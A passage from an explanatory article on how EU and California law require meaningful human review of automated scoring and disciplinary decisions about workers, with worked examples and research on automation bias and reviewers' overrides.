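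In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA had argued that it decided nothing, which would have meant it owed the applicant no explanation. The bank could not have given one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

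The case concerned credit, but the reasoning probably applies to scores for workers too. Suppose a supplier rates a company's temporary staff from 0 to 100 for reliability, and managers decline to renew the contracts of 97 of the 100 workers who score below 40. Although managers sign every letter, the score effectively determines the outcome, so the supplier could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the signatures.

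The managers may follow the score because it is usually right, but that would make no difference under Article 22, which concerns who or what makes the decision, not how accurate it is. A company that wants its managers to decide has to give them other information, such as the worker's record and reply, and let them overrule the score because of it. CEC European Managers, a federation of managers' associations, argues that managers also need to know enough to question the supplier. A manager who doesn't know that a reliability score counts hospital appointments as absences cannot discount the score for that reason.

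### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak.

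The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or regulator, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's.

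A useful explanation for the packer would be, "The software divided 488 parcels by eight hours. At 75 an hour or more, it would not have recommended a warning." From this, the packer can see that the calculation included the two hours without a printer. The packer would miss the mistake if given a formula with 40 weights, or told only that the software "considers productivity and other factors".

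If a manager asks a chatbot to write the reasons for a decision, its text may not match what the software did. The manager needs the inputs and the calculation from the system that produced the score, and can use the chatbot only to make them easier to read.

### From legal duties to the manager's screen

Newer laws go beyond the GDPR by describing what the person reviewing a decision must be able to do. The EU's AI Act classes many systems that recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults and interpret their output correctly. People overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26,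 employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The AI Act covers only artificial intelligence, and the OECD points out that many algorithmic management tools use simpler technology. A fixed rule that issues a warning after three late arrivals might fall outside the Act but could still produce an automated decision under the GDPR.

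The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. They have a right to have important decisions explained and reviewed by a human, and to receive a written reply within two weeks of requesting a review. The companies must also give reviewers the authority to override the software and protect them from dismissal for doing so. An override button alone is not enough, because reviewers who expect trouble for rejecting the software's advice can't freely use it.

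The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive can cover companies outside the gig economy if they offer services through an app or website and use automated systems to organise the work. The directive also bans certain uses of data, so some information should never appear on a manager's screen. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) lists private conversations, tracking of off-duty workers and predictions of who will join a union.

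Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only three countries with a law in place, the same group without Lithuania, and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can sue governments that miss the deadline, but the process can take years. Meanwhile, couriers in Germany have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

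California passed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier version. From 1 July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice that names a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data the system used. In a legal dispute, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

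The law does not clearly require managers to look beyond the data the system used. The reviewer may corroborate a decision with other evidence, such as evaluations by supervisors and interviews with witnesses, or with that same data. In the warehouse, a manager could confirm that the packer handled 488 parcels and worked eight hours, and approve the warning. Both figures are correct, but the manager could not tell from them that the printer was broken. The law would forbid the warning if the manager found out about the printer and concluded that the output was misleading. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a trade union can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

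The table shows how an interface could meet these duties. The last column contains suggestions, not wording from the laws.

| Law | Applies from | What the manager has to be able to do | What the screen could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Reach a decision independently of the software | The worker's reply beside the score, before any approval |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | 2018 | Say how the worker's data led to the result | The inputs, the calculation and what would have changed the result |
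| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | Understand the system's limits, and disregard, reverse or stop it | Known weaknesses, an override and a stop control |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due 2 December 2026 | Decide every suspension and dismissal, and review disputed ones | No automatic block, and a countdown to the two-week deadline |
| California's Senate Bill 947 | 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the output or drop it | Source data, separate evidence and a "cannot corroborate" option |

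An employer could add all of these features and still get symbolic reviews. For example, it could respond to the concern about automation bias with a banner reading "Do not rely on this score alone", but general warnings did little to stop consultants from following GPT-4. Showing the manager a relevant weakness, such as "this rate includes time when equipment was out of order", would probably help more.

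### Does human review protect workers or the system?

Ben Green's experiments with Yiling Chen had found that people could not judge an algorithm's accuracy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and criticised the whole approach. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer seems to make them safe. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the reviewer instead of on those who chose the algorithm.

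Green's argument is about governments, but it could also apply to a company, as an invented case shows. A platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 commit fraud. Its software flags 90 of the fraudsters and 2% of the 9,900 honest drivers, which is 198 people. More than two thirds of the 288 flagged drivers are therefore honest. If human reviewers do fairly well, clearing half of the flagged honest drivers and none of the fraudsters, the company closes 189 accounts. It can say that a person approved every closure, although more than half of the accounts (99) belong to honest drivers.

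Most bail judges, and managers who often overruled hiring tests, had poor records with their overrides, which supports Green's doubts about reviewers. But he does not show that removing the reviewer would help. Without one, the platform would have closed the accounts of all 198 honest drivers.

Defenders of human review can reply that symbolic reviews fail because reviewers lack authority, information, time or training. Some evidence supports each of these explanations, but none of it comes from dismissals.

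The best evidence on authority and information comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could also see the allegation and the family's records, which may be how they recognised the errors. The packer's manager would need similar information, such as a list of equipment faults beside the packing rate.

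The evidence on time is less direct. The testers who approved commands for a programming agent refused fewer dangerous ones as the number of requests grew, which suggests that long queues weaken reviews but does not show how many minutes a good review needs. As for training, a tutorial on a system's specific limitations reduced overreliance in Chiang and Yin's experiment. A similar tutorial in the warehouse could show managers past warnings that turned out to be caused by broken equipment, including some that looked convincing.

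Green's own remedy is to make an organisation show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that its planned form of human oversight works, before using either. For government algorithms, he also wants the public to have a say. A company could gather much of this evidence before launch by testing its reviewers on old cases with known outcomes.

Improving the software can also make a proper review practical. If two people each spent half an hour on every flagged driver, the reviews would take 288 hours of work. Suppose the platform required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, so that the software flagged 70 of the 100 fraudsters and only about 20 honest drivers. The same review would then take about 90 hours. If the reviewers again cleared half the honest drivers flagged, about 10 would lose their accounts instead of 99, though 20 more fraudsters would keep theirs.
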